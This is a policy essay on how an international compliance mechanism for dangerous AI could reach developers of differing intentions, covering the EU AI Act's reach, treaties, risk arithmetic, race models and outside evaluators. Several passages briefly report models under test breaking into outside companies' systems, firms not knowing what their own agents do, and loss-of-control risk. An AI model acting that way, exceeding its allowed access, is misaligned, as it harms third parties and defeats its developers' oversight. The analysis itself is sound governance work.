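# International compliance rules for dangerous AI when developers have different intentions

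## Why a rule made in one country does not bind developers elsewhere

The European Union and a handful of American states have passed laws on the most capable AI models, but none of these laws applies to every developer that could build one. A developer here means any firm, state body, laboratory or group that trains or substantially modifies AI models. A government can fine, inspect or shut down a company that has offices, customers or property on its territory, but it can do very little to a laboratory that has none of these there. The usual proposal for closing this gap is an international compliance mechanism, in which states agree on a common rule and on the reporting, checking and penalties to enforce it. No such mechanism exists for advanced AI yet. Its designers would have to account for developers who would comply gladly, developers who would rather not, and some who would hide what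 they were doing.

People who propose such a mechanism mostly have three dangers in mind. A model might help someone make a weapon that kills very large numbers of people. It might carry out cyberattacks on the scale of a national power grid. Or its operators might lose control of it, meaning that it acts against their intentions and they cannot stop it. All three are on the European Commission's list of large-scale risks, which Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) reproduces. Experts disagree about how likely these dangers are. In the International AI Safety Report of January 2025, Yoshua Bengio and colleagues recorded that some experts thought loss of control implausible, some thought it likely, and others thought it fairly unlikely but worth attention because the damage would be so severe. This disagreement affects how much cost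 and intrusion a mechanism would justify more than it affects how the mechanism would have to work.

### What it takes to build a model

A hypothetical firm trains a large language model by running a program with a great many adjustable numbers, called parameters, over trillions of words of text. After each batch, an algorithm shifts the numbers slightly to improve the model's predictions. The finished numbers, called weights, are most of what the firm has paid for, because anyone with a copy of them and suitable hardware can run the model. They can also modify it with far less computation than the original training took. A trillion parameters at two bytes each take up about two terabytes, which fits on a portable drive. If the firm publishes the weights, the model is called an open-weight model, and the firm cannot recover the copies others have made.

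Developers train AI models on specialised chips, which firms install by the thousand in data centres with enough power and cooling to run them all at once. Analysts usually measure a training run by the number of floating-point operations (FLOP) the chips perform, each a single arithmetic operation such as a multiplication. This calculation is generally called compute. Because chips differ in speed, analysts count them in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips with the same computing power. An H100 can perform at most about 10^15 operations a second at the precision common in training, and perhaps 40% of that in practice. At that rate, a run of 10^25 FLOP would occupy 10,000 H100s for about a month, or 1,000 of them for most of a year.

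### One firm under the EU AI Act

Suppose the firm works in Lyon, sells in Europe, and used 3 × 10^25 FLOP for its training run. The EU AI Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP matches the most advanced models and carries "systemic risk". According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the firm must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing that threshold or learning that it will. It must then test the model, including by deliberately trying to make it misbehave, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents, and protect the model and hardware against intruders. The firm may argue that its model is less capable than the compute suggests, but the Commission decides. The Act does not forbid training a model of this size or require a licence for it.

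Even a developer in Lyon can fall outside the EU AI Act. Article 2 excludes systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, and models developed and put into service solely for scientific research. It also excludes research, testing and development before a model goes on the market or into service, except for testing in real-world conditions. A group that downloads open weights and retrains them usually does not take on the duties of a provider (the Act's word for whoever develops a model and puts it on the market). The European Commission counts a modifier as a new provider only if the modification used more than a third of the original training compute, and much harmful retraining would need far less.

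If the firm moved to Singapore but kept its European customers, almost nothing would change on paper. The Act covers providers who place a model on the Union market, wherever they are based, and a foreign firm must also appoint a representative in the Union. "Placing on the market" is a broad term. The Commission's examples, as listed by the law firm Freshfields, include an API, a cloud service, a web chatbot, and a public repository. Payment is not necessary, so a laboratory that gives its weights away may well be a provider under the Act. The exemptions for open-source models do not apply if the model carries systemic risk.

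If the firm instead stays in Singapore and sells only in Asia, the Act does not cover the model itself, though one clause can still apply to AI systems whose output is used in the Union. If the firm sells to nobody and keeps the model for its own staff, whether the Act applies is an open question, according to Pistillo's (2025) clause-by-clause analysis, *Internal Deployment in the AI Act*. He finds several ways the Act could apply, each requiring some connection to Europe, such as an engineer in a Dublin office who uses the internal system or research results that the firm sends to European staff.

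The argument Pistillo finds most persuasive for general-purpose models rests on a recital (an explanatory passage before the articles of the law). Under this recital, a model counts as placed on the market once its maker builds it into its own system and puts that system into service. But the recital also exempts a firm that uses its own model for purely internal processes, so long as these are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights. A great deal of money would depend on whether a model that helps to train the firm's next commercial product is "essential" to that product. The Commission's guidelines give its own reading, but they are not binding, and only the Court of Justice of the European Union can give an authoritative one.

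A firm could also claim the research exemption, but Pistillo doubts that this would help it much. He borrows a distinction from REACH, the EU's chemicals law, between controlled experiments on less than a tonne of a substance a year and research aimed at a product. By analogy, training a small model to show some fault so that researchers can study it would count as science, but using a powerful model to speed up work on the next product would not. He concedes that the line is blurry, since science can be done on an enormous scale, as at the Large Hadron Collider, and the results of pure research can be used in next year's commercial model.

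If the firm in Singapore has no European staff, customers or output, none of Pistillo's routes applies, and EU law does not restrict what it trains.

### Why a model can be dangerous before anyone sells it

This matters because some of the dangers begin before a model is sold. The best models are often ones that companies have not yet released. OpenAI used GPT-4 internally for six months before the public could try it, and Pistillo cites an estimate by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, that in early 2026 internal models were on average about two months ahead of public ones. Thieves can steal unreleased weights, and staff can misuse them. A company can also use its best model to help design and train the successor, and the fear is that capabilities will then rise faster than people can check the results. Testing can have effects beyond the laboratory too. In the summer of 2026,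 models under test at OpenAI and Anthropic broke into the systems of outside companies.

Those incidents started a dispute over the scope of the Act that remains unresolved. *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) cites lawyers who hold that the research exemption puts testing out of the regulator's reach. The New Indian Express' *EU vows AI rules will protect Europeans. Will they?* reports a similar warning from four members of the European Parliament, including Brando Benifei, who led the negotiation of the Act. They say current rules do not apply to research, testing or development. The Commission rejects this, but one of its officials took a narrower position in Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*, saying that the Commission will not apply the rules during testing, but that they do apply if a model gets out of the test environment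 and affects the EU market.

The official's formula is sensible, and it might even cover the firm in Singapore that sells nothing in Europe, but no court has tested it. It also applies only after a model has escaped, which is too late if the aim was to prevent the escape. Jurisdiction after the event is worth very little when a weapon has killed many people or a system's makers can no longer stop it.

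### What the Commission can do in practice

The European Commission's AI Office has been able to enforce the rules on general-purpose AI models since 2 August 2026. According to Help Net Security, it can demand technical documents, run its own evaluations, order corrective steps and impose fines. Fines for providers of these models can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission can also interview a company's staff during an investigation and cut the company off from the European market, according to AP's *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking* (2026).

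The European Commission began to use these powers within weeks. Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, dates the first formal requests to 24 August, while Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives 29 August. Mondaq reports that one set of questions, on security, outside evaluation and monitoring, went to developers of some of the world's most advanced models, and another went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data. Chinese companies were among the recipients, according to Arab 48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026), so the Act has some practical reach outside the EU.

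A regulator can send a letter abroad more easily than it can enforce a fine there, though. States often make rules about conduct in other countries, but under long-standing international law they may not send officials to enforce those rules without the other country's permission. The Commission can go after a firm's European revenue or assets, but if the firm has neither, the Commission depends on the firm's home government. That dependence can affect even initial testing of a model. The New Indian Express reports that the EU waited months to test Mythos, an Anthropic model, following American export control orders, and that an EU official admitted the same could happen again.

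### The Brussels effect and whom it misses

There is a good argument that this understates Europe's influence. Anu Bradford, a law professor at Columbia University, coined the term "Brussels effect" for the way European rules spread abroad without a treaty, and developed the idea in her 2020 book of that name. A company that wants European customers has to meet European standards for them, and if making two versions of its product costs more than making one, it will meet those standards everywhere. Bradford says this requires a large market, a regulator with the ability and will to set strict rules, a target that cannot easily move (consumers rather than capital), and a product that is hard to split into European and non-European versions.

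The argument is fairly strong for a developer that sells in Europe. A firm trains a model once, so if it tests the weights for dangerous abilities before a European launch, it has also tested the weights it will sell in Jakarta. Similarly, a data centre that is secure against thieves is secure for every customer. *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) reported that Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI have all signed the EU's Code of Practice, a voluntary document that companies can use to show that they comply.

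Developers can vary a model's release by region much more easily than its training. Meta did not sign the Code (which does not free it from the Act), and one clause in its 2025 licence terms for the multimodal Llama 4 models withheld rights from individuals and companies based in the EU. The threat of exclusion is also risky for Europe, which relies deeply on American software companies, as AP notes. Soares reports that after Brussels announced a fine of €890 million on Google under a different law, President Trump warned that the bloc would pay "a very big price". The EU only partly meets Bradford's condition of a capable regulator. The AI Office has around 125 staff, which Benifei considers nowhere near enough.

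Under Bradford's own conditions, the Brussels effect would not reach a developer with no European business. Neither a military laboratory nor a criminal group that retrains published weights has sales to lose. A state-backed firm may find its home market large enough, and a company may earn more by using its best model than by selling access to it. Most frontier firms today want European customers, so the Brussels effect probably covers most of them. But it misses a disproportionate share of the developers that give the most cause for concern about compliance.

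### American state laws and the White House accord

American state laws work on the same principle but apply to smaller markets. California's SB 53, passed in 2025, is clearer than the EU's law about internal use of models. As Pistillo points out, it expressly requires large frontier developers to assess and manage catastrophic risk from such use. That clause matters more than the state's size would suggest because several of the leading American laboratories have their headquarters there. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, covers frontier models that a developer builds, deploys or operates at least partly in New York. Illinois has its own measure, SB 315. All these laws are limited in reach because an American court has power over an outside company only if the company has sufficient contact with the state. The firm in Singapore that sells nothing in America and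 has no staff there has no such contact.

On 29 September 2026, President Trump signed a White House accord with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. The accord covers internal controls and outside auditors, but it is voluntary and legally unenforceable, as NDTV Profit reported in *‘Robust Internal Control’* (2026). An accord like this may improve the habits of companies that already meant to behave well, but the government cannot use it to compel a signatory that changes its mind. It also does not apply to developers that did not sign, including all those outside the United States.

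### What a treaty can add

International law does not automatically fill the gaps in national law, because under Article 34 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a treaty creates neither obligations nor rights for a state without that state's consent. A state that has not joined a treaty, called a non-party, does not violate it by doing what it forbids. India and Pakistan never joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, so their 1998 nuclear tests did not violate it.

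Treaties usually bind states rather than companies, and each state must then bind its own firms. Article VII of the Chemical Weapons Convention, for example, obliges every party to prohibit people and companies on its territory from doing what the Convention forbids the state to do, to back the prohibition with criminal law, and to extend that law to its own nationals abroad. Similarly, an AI treaty would reach a firm in Singapore only if Singapore joined and then passed and enforced a law. If Singapore joined and did nothing, the other parties would have a complaint against Singapore but no direct claim on the firm.

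The UN Security Council offers a partial way around the need for consent, because it can impose duties on all member states. In 2004, its Resolution 1540 required every state to adopt laws against the spread of nuclear, chemical and biological weapons to non-state groups. But each of the five permanent members has a veto, and two of them, the United States and China, are home to nearly all the leading AI developers. A Council resolution on AI might therefore bind other states once those two had agreed, though it is unlikely to bind either of them against its will.

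Existing treaties do not cover dangerous AI developed in other countries. The first binding treaty on AI, the Council of Europe's Framework Convention of 2024, concerns human rights, democracy and the rule of law, and excludes national defence. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reported in November that the EU was interested in a global AI deal after the American midterm elections. The contents of such a deal are still undecided.

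### The four parts of a compliance mechanism

Any agreement needs four working parts if states are to keep it. The first is the rule, which sets out what developers may not do, or must do before they go ahead. The second is reporting, in which developers and states file declarations of their chips, data centres and training runs. The third is verification, which means checking, without relying on trust, that a party does what it agreed to do. Verification has to cover what the declarations leave out as well as what they contain. The fourth is response, which is what the parties do about a breach, from requesting an explanation to imposing a penalty.

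The AI Act contains a version of all four for developers within its reach, but in its first months of enforcement one part has lagged behind the others. In November 2026 Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, told journalists in Lisbon that companies had been reporting incidents as the law requires. ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) reports that the Commission nonetheless lacked an overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press. Virkkunen said this was partly because companies sometimes do not know what their own agents are doing. The AI Office had therefore sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions, including how many incidents there had been and which took place in Europe.

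These companies respond to inquiries, and the law lets the regulator fine them. Even with the rule and the duty to report both in force, the Commission still had to ask the companies themselves for the basic count. That reliance would have made it easier for a developer to conceal an incident if it wanted to.

Each of the four parts is harder between states, because no authority has power over them as the Commission has over a company in Lyon. A government has to agree beforehand to admit inspectors who may embarrass it. If the inspectors find a breach, the other governments have to carry out the response themselves and bear the losses it causes them. For the firm in Singapore that trains only for its own use, the agreement works if Singapore adopts the rule, collects honest declarations, lets outsiders check them and accepts the consequences when something is wrong. If Singapore stays out,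 the other states can only apply pressure from outside and learn what they can from a distance.

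## Estimating the danger left when some developers do not comply

A mechanism that most developers obey still leaves some danger, and the amount depends on which developers ignore it as well as on how many do. Suppose developer i has a probability p_i of causing a catastrophe over some fixed period, and that the developers' chances are independent of one another. The chance that developer i causes no catastrophe is 1 − p_i. Multiplying these terms together for all the developers gives the chance that nobody causes one, so the chance of at least one catastrophe is

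1 − Π(1 − p_i)

where Π is the sign for multiplying a series of terms. Nobody knows the real values of p_i, and the figures below are invented. The formula is still useful for comparing one pattern of compliance with another.

If ten developers each have a 2% chance of causing a catastrophe, the chance that all ten avoid one is 0.98¹⁰, or 81.7%, so the total risk is 18.3%. If an agreement persuades eight of them to cut their risk to 0.2% and the other two carry on as before, the total risk falls to 5.5%. The two holdouts alone would pose a 4% risk.

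Suppose instead that nine developers comply, at 0.2% each, and the tenth is reckless, at 20%. The total risk is 21.4%, which is higher than for ten ordinary developers with no agreement. Making the nine perfectly safe would only lower the total to 20%, but getting the tenth down to 2% would lower it to below 4%. The share of developers that comply is therefore a poor measure of success. Nine in ten comply here, compared with eight in ten in the previous example, yet the risk is nearly four times as large.

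The period matters too. If the 5.5% were an annual figure and stayed constant, the risk over ten years would be about 43%.

### When the risks are correlated

Developers' risks would probably be correlated, because developers use similar training methods, run similar tests and copy one another. A hidden flaw in a common method would affect many models at once. Suppose there is a 10% chance that such a flaw exists. If it does, each of ten developers has an independent 20% chance of causing a catastrophe, and if it doesn't, there is no danger. Each developer's overall risk is still 2%, but the chance of at least one catastrophe is 8.9%, compared with 18.3% if the risks were fully independent, because catastrophes are more likely to occur together.

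Compliance achieves less in this case. If eight of the ten developers again cut their risk to a tenth, the total risk falls to 4.6%, a reduction of about half, compared with 70% in the independent case. If the flaw exists, the two holdouts have a 36% chance between them of causing a catastrophe, whatever the other eight do.

If ten developers each have a 2% chance of failure, the chance that at least one fails can lie between 2%, if they all fail together or not at all, and 20%, if one failure rules out the others. Assuming independence gives about 18%, near the top of that range. A more serious weakness is that the formula treats each developer's chance of failure, p_i, as fixed, when one developer's conduct may change how careful the others are.

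### Well-meaning developers who judge differently

A developer can be dangerous without wanting to harm anyone. In *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) consider a group of agents who all want what is best for everyone, and any of whom can take an action that affects them all. If each acts on its own judgement, somebody will take the action more often than is good for the group, which they call the unilateralist's curse. One of their examples is the introduction of rabbits to Australia, which any of many people could have done alone. Thomas Austin, a landowner, imported them in 1859, believing that a few could do little harm.

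In their model, each of N agents estimates a project's true value V* with some random error and goes ahead if the estimate is positive. If the project is harmful (V* below zero), each agent has probability p of wrongly judging it worthwhile, and the probability that at least one does so is 1 − (1 − p)^N. This is the remaining-risk formula with the same probability for everyone. If each developer has a 5% chance of wrongly judging a dangerous project safe, the chance that at least one does is 22.6% with five developers and 64.2% with twenty.

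Even if none of these agents is biased, the most optimistic estimate decides the outcome, and the highest of many estimates tends to be too high, just as the winner of an auction tends to have overvalued the prize. AI developers read much of the same research, so their errors are probably less independent than the model assumes, which makes them more likely to share a mistake and less likely to make one alone.

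Bostrom and colleagues suggest several remedies for the unilateralist's curse. The agents can share their evidence and reasoning. Each can require a larger estimated benefit before acting, since an agent that finds itself alone in favour has reason to doubt its own estimate. *Rational unilateralists aren't so cursed*, a LessWrong post, similarly argues that whether the curse afflicts agents depends on how they reason. The agents can also defer to a vote or an institution, as American microbiologists did in 1974 when they stopped recombinant DNA research until they could agree on guidelines, which they did at the Asilomar conference the following February.

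Deferring to national law on AI recreates the problem between nations, as Bostrom and colleagues point out, because the country that judges a project most favourably is the most likely to allow it. This is a good argument for an international rule even among governments that trust one another's motives.

The unilateralist's curse also works in reverse when any one member can block an action. If a treaty needs every signatory to ratify it before it takes effect, the most pessimistic signatory decides whether it does. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which requires ratification by 44 named states, dates from 1996 and still has not taken effect. An AI agreement would do better to take effect once the states with most of the chips have joined.

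The main objection is that acting alone seems to have often turned out well in the past. Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, though most of his colleagues with access to them would presumably have voted against it. Bostrom and colleagues reply that people may remember the successes better than the failures, and that earlier societies may have been so deferential that a little more unilateralism helped them. This reply is only partly convincing, because a rule that stops mistaken optimists will sometimes stop a developer who was right, and the public will lose whatever that project would have produced. That loss seems acceptable when a mistake could be catastrophic and irreversible, but much less so for ordinary models.

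Differences of judgement and differences of intention call for different treatment. A developer that goes ahead because it believes its model is safe may stop when it sees another laboratory's test results. Test results will not stop a developer that knows the danger and goes ahead anyway, either because it expects to keep the profits while others bear most of the harm or because it wants the harm. A detailed account of what a model can do might even help that developer. The two developers look the same from outside when training starts, so an inspector learns more from how they respond to the evidence.

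### Developers who are afraid of coming second

Developers can also agree about the danger, mean no harm, and still skimp on safety because a rival might finish first. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models this as a race between n teams to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, a random number between 0 and µ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI causes a disaster with probability 1 − s and otherwise works.

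A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is enmity. At e = 0 a team does not mind who wins, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. The number µ measures how much skill matters compared with risk-taking. When µ is small, the easiest way to win is to cut precautions.

Suppose first that no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. All the teams then choose the same s, and each wins with probability 1/n. If one team lowers its safety by a small amount ε, two things change:

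- Its chance of winning rises by ε/µ. Winning, instead of losing to a rival, is worth s × e to it, so it expects to gain εse/µ.
- It would have won anyway with probability 1/n, and in that case it now runs an extra risk ε of disaster, so it expects to lose ε/n.

The gain and the loss balance at s = µ/(en). If that value is more than 1, teams choose full safety. Either way, the result is a Nash equilibrium, meaning that no team can do better by changing only its own choice. With µ = 1 and e = 1, two teams choose s = 0.5 and run a 50% risk of disaster, while five teams choose s = 0.2 and run an 80% risk. Each extra team lowers everyone's chance of winning, so each has less to lose by being careless.

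Armstrong and colleagues then vary what the teams know. If every team knows how capable the others are, the most capable team wins and takes only as much care as its lead allows. If it leads the second team by Δ and the enmity between teams is e, it sets its safety at Δ/e, so a team that is 0.3 ahead at full enmity takes 30% of full precautions. The table shows the risk of disaster that their formulas give for some invented values.

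| Case | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows only its own | Everyone knows all of them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, µ = 2, e = 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Five teams, µ = 2, e = 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| Two teams, µ = 0.5, e = 0.5 | 50% | 78% | 67% |

Ignorance is safest in every row, and this holds throughout the model. In the third row, where enmity is low and skill matters little, full disclosure is safer than private knowledge, so more knowledge does not always increase the danger. Adding teams usually raises the danger, but not always. If each team knows only its own capability and skill matters a great deal (µ = 5, e = 0.5), the risk is 3% with two teams and 1.3% with five, because only weak teams take risks in that setting and a weak team is unlikely to beat four others.

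The percentages are not forecasts, because the model assumes a single race with a single winner, the same enmity between all teams, and no way to observe a rival's precautions or bargain over them. Real developers release new AI models every few months and can adjust as they go. The direction of the results seems more credible than their size, especially the finding that a leader with a rival close behind has a strong reason to take fewer precautions.

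### What declarations should contain

The race model suggests that a declaration should show that the party making it is keeping the rule, without showing how close that party is to overtaking anyone. An international inspectorate would need to know where the chips are, how large the training runs were, and how the models did on tests for dangerous abilities. The other parties mainly need to know whether the declaration was accurate and whether anyone crossed a limit. They do not need each laboratory's test scores or its forecast for the next model.

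Armstrong and colleagues note that secrecy can get in the way of building trust, so parties that are already friendly might reasonably share more. Also, information causes harm in the model because teams are free to choose how careful to be. If inspectors could hold every team to s = 1, what the teams knew about one another would not matter. The case for keeping capability results confidential is therefore stronger when checks are weaker.

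The model's safest case depends on developers' ignorance, which confidential declarations would not restore, because developers publish their scores when they release an AI model and two governments now test and rank rival AI models in public. A mechanism could still protect information about unreleased AI models, which a nervous competitor would most want.

### Whether only a few developers matter

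In most of these calculations, the danger grows with the number of developers. A common objection to a broad agreement is that only a few firms in the United States and China can build frontier models, the most capable at a given time, so a deal between those two governments would cover nearly all the danger.

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, combines many tests into a single score called the Epoch Capabilities Index. In its May 2026 figures, recent models from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Meta scored between about 155 and 159, and Kimi K2.6, from the Chinese firm Moonshot, scored just under 152.

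The hardware is even more concentrated. The MIRI Technical Governance Team, which proposes an international halt to the development of superintelligence (AI far more capable than people), reports that American companies, mostly Nvidia, design the vast majority of AI chips. The Taiwanese firm TSMC makes almost all of them in a couple of plants. Only the Dutch company ASML builds the lithography machines those plants need, and three firms dominate the market for the chips' memory. Replicating this supply chain would be extremely difficult for a country outside it.

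The reply is that dangerous abilities do not stay at the frontier. Once a leading model can do something, other developers' models can usually do it within months, and several of those developers publish their weights. Three organisations have tried to measure the delay:

- Epoch AI compares the best open-weight and closed models on its index.
- CAISI (2026), the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, uses a method from educational testing that treats models as students and tasks as exam questions. It estimates each model's ability and then looks for the older American model with the same ability. It evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro this way in April, publishing the results in May, and later a second Chinese model in CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026).
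- The UK government's AI Security Institute looked only at hacking, in AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026.

| Estimate | Model | Abilities tested | Months behind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | Best open-weight models since January | General | 4 on average |
| CAISI, May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | General | About 8 |
| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | General | About 6 |
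| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | Cyber | About 4 |
| AISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro | Cyber | 4 to 7 |

The choice of test explains much of the disagreement. DeepSeek's own results put V4 Pro about two months behind the leading American models, but CAISI included unpublished tests and estimated eight months. V4 Pro scored 90% against 96% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 on a public set of graduate-level science questions, but 44% against 78% on an unpublished programming test. *How far behind are open models*, a LessWrong analysis, concluded that public benchmarks understate the gap by almost a factor of two.

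Popularity rankings make the gap look smaller still. In July, Axios' *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (2026) reported that Moonshot's Kimi K3 had tied OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on the Arena text ranking. The same month, UK AISI / CAISI (2026) jointly assessed K3's hacking skills and found them well below the frontier. K3 did not achieve full control of the target program in any of 41 exploit-writing tasks, while the best models did so in an average of 20. The private tests seem a better guide for a mechanism concerned with dangerous abilities, and they suggest a lag of roughly four to eight months.

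It is less clear whether the lag is shrinking. AISI measured a lag of 6 to 10 months for most of 2025 and a shorter one in 2026. But it warned that its result does not predict whether open-weight models will match the large jumps in hacking ability that it saw in April 2026 from Anthropic's Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. More recently, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* listed an estimate, dated 16 October, that the leading open-weight model, GLM-5.3, is 6 to 7 months behind on Epoch's own cyber index. The two organisations use different tests, so this is weak evidence of a widening gap. All the estimates compare released models. The lag behind the best model in existence is probably somewhat longer, given METR's estimate that internal models have a two-month lead.

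Models behind the frontier can still be dangerous. In one of ten attempts, Kimi K3 completed a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. However, the network had no active defenders. According to Epoch AI, GLM-5.3 turned published security fixes from six Firefox releases into working attacks on users who had not yet received the update, at a cost of roughly $1,000 per release.

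The number of developers whose compliance matters depends on how long ago frontier models first reached a dangerous ability. At first there may be three or four. Some months later there are also several Chinese firms, and CAISI noted in November 2025 that their number was growing. If any developer publishes its model's weights, which cannot be withdrawn once released, the count also includes every group able to retrain the model. The compute needed to reach a given ability also keeps falling.

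In an invented example, three leading developers each have a 0.5% chance of causing a catastrophe, for a total risk of 1.5%. If 200 groups then retrain a published model, and each has a 0.1% chance of causing a catastrophe with it, this raises the total to 19.4%, assuming the risks are independent. The true figure would be lower because the 200 groups all start from the same model, so their risks would be strongly correlated. But even a small risk per group adds up when nobody limits the number of groups.

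Supporters of the two-country view can answer that a delay is still valuable. AISI describes it as preparation time, in which defenders with access to the best closed models can repair weaknesses before attackers have similar tools. This works reasonably well for software, where a fix can reach most users in weeks. A few months' notice helps much less against a new biological weapon, and even less against a system that its makers cannot control.

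The MIRI Technical Governance Team expects that if the leading country alone halted frontier AI development, the country in second place would catch up and continue. At the lags in the table, catching up would take less than a year. These lag estimates may exaggerate the danger, because they come from a period when followers could learn from the leaders' published research and train on the outputs of their models. If the leaders stopped, some of that help would stop too, and nobody has measured how fast the followers would move without it.

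The two-country view is mostly right that the United States and China have to agree first. An agreement without them would miss nearly all the frontier developers, and one that included them and the chip-making countries could restrict the hardware that everyone else needs. But the view is much less reliable about whom the rule must eventually cover. If a two-country agreement let American and Chinese firms publish dangerous weights, or did nothing about developers elsewhere, it might control the danger for only a few months after each advance.

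## Sorting developers by what they intend and what they are able to do

The developers that an agreement must eventually cover would break it for different reasons, and a measure that stops one may do nothing about another. A large fine can deter a company that counts costs, but it cannot teach a company to contain its own models, and a group that wants to kill people will ignore it. For the designer of a mechanism, it helps to distinguish seven kinds of developer:

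- careful and willing developers, which would take the required precautions even if nobody asked
- conditional compliers, which keep a rule only if they believe their rivals keep it too
- willing developers that lack the skill to do what they have promised
- developers that look for profit in a gap in the rules
- developers that oppose the rule on principle
- state-backed developers that want a secret advantage
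- developers that intend harm

How a developer is classified depends on the rule in question, since the same company might willingly publish its test results but refuse to delay a product. Developers also differ in their ability to build a dangerous model and to keep it under control. Building one requires chips and skilled staff, or a copy of somebody else's weights, while controlling it requires quite different skills. A developer that can build such a model but not control it is dangerous whatever it intends.

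Careful developers are the easiest to deal with, though they can still be wrong about whether a model is safe. They mostly need clear rules and other laboratories' test results.

### Companies that want their rivals to stop too

Anthropic's commitment on dangerous models now depends partly on what its rivals do. In *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), Anthropic committed not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless its safeguards kept the risk acceptable. In the rewritten policy, *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), which took effect on 24 February, it explained that the old commitment had applied whether or not other developers did the same, and that it could not commit to the strictest measures alone. It argued that if one developer paused while others went ahead without strong precautions, the least careful developers would set the pace.

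An appendix to the new policy covers "highly capable" models, roughly those that could compress two years of AI progress at the 2018–2024 rate into one. Anthropic will delay such a model if it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, but only while it believes it has a significant lead. It will also delay if it has strong evidence that every competitor at that level has contained the risk of catastrophe and its own precautions are weaker than theirs. Neither commitment applies if a careless rival is close behind. The race model of Armstrong and colleagues also predicts little caution in that situation. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), the version reached by July, still has an appendix on competitors.

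A company looking for an excuse could have written the same appendix, and outsiders can't be sure whether this one is sincere. According to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the research organisation GovAI, Anthropic had a second reason for the change. Under the old policy, declaring that a model had reached a higher danger threshold would have triggered costly measures or even a pause, so the company had an incentive not to declare it. An international rule would have the same flaw if it left developers worse off for reporting honestly than for staying silent.

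A conditional complier needs a mechanism that makes it confident enough that its rival will comply. For example, suppose a company and its rival can each keep a rule or race. The company values the outcome at 4 if both keep the rule, 3 if only the rival keeps it, 2 if both race, and 0 if only the company keeps it. If the rival complies with probability p, keeping the rule is worth 4p on average and racing is worth 3p + 2(1 − p), or p + 2. The company does better by complying if p is above two thirds.

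Suppose the company initially thinks its rival is as likely to cheat as not, and inspectors then check the rival and find nothing. If the checks catch a proportion c of cheats and never accuse an innocent developer, the company's estimate of the chance that its rival is complying rises from 50% to 1/(2 − c). With c = 0.4 it is 62.5%, and the company still races. With c = 0.8 it is 83%, and the company complies. The company switches from racing to complying only if the checks catch at least half of all cheats.

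The share of cheats that checks must catch rises steeply with the number of rivals. With five rivals who decide independently, any one of whom could undermine the agreement, that share is about 92%. Anthropic's appendix calls for evidence about all competitors at the relevant level, but the company concedes that it will often lack the information to tell whether its conditions hold. A mechanism could supply that information, but rough checks would not be enough.

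### What the companies did about outside evaluators

In September 2026, Amodei (2026), who runs Anthropic, committed the company in *We Must Pace the Frontier* to giving outside evaluators ongoing, employee-like access so that they could check whether it followed its own safety practices. He did not wait for anyone else, so on this point Anthropic acted as a careful and willing developer. He left limits on the pace of progress to coordination among companies, and then among governments. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* reported that he also insisted a slowdown must not let China overtake the United States and its allies. The same month, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, agreed about pacing and said that OpenAI would also give evaluators employee-like access, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes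 Three-Step Plan*.

Anthropic announced on 15 October that its evaluators had started. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reported that six people from METR had company hardware, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. They could not access customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture. Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings on risks, incidents and practices, but it can require narrow redactions, which METR may dispute in public. Reuters had reported earlier that week that both companies sought significant control over what reviewers could publish.

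OpenAI's arrangement is narrower. Its *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, names four outside assessors. One of them, Apollo Research, is sending six people for four months under "scoped rules of access", according to its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). If an OpenAI employee not on an approved list approaches Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that none of the assessors can read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for this kind of work and that it expects to deepen the relationships.

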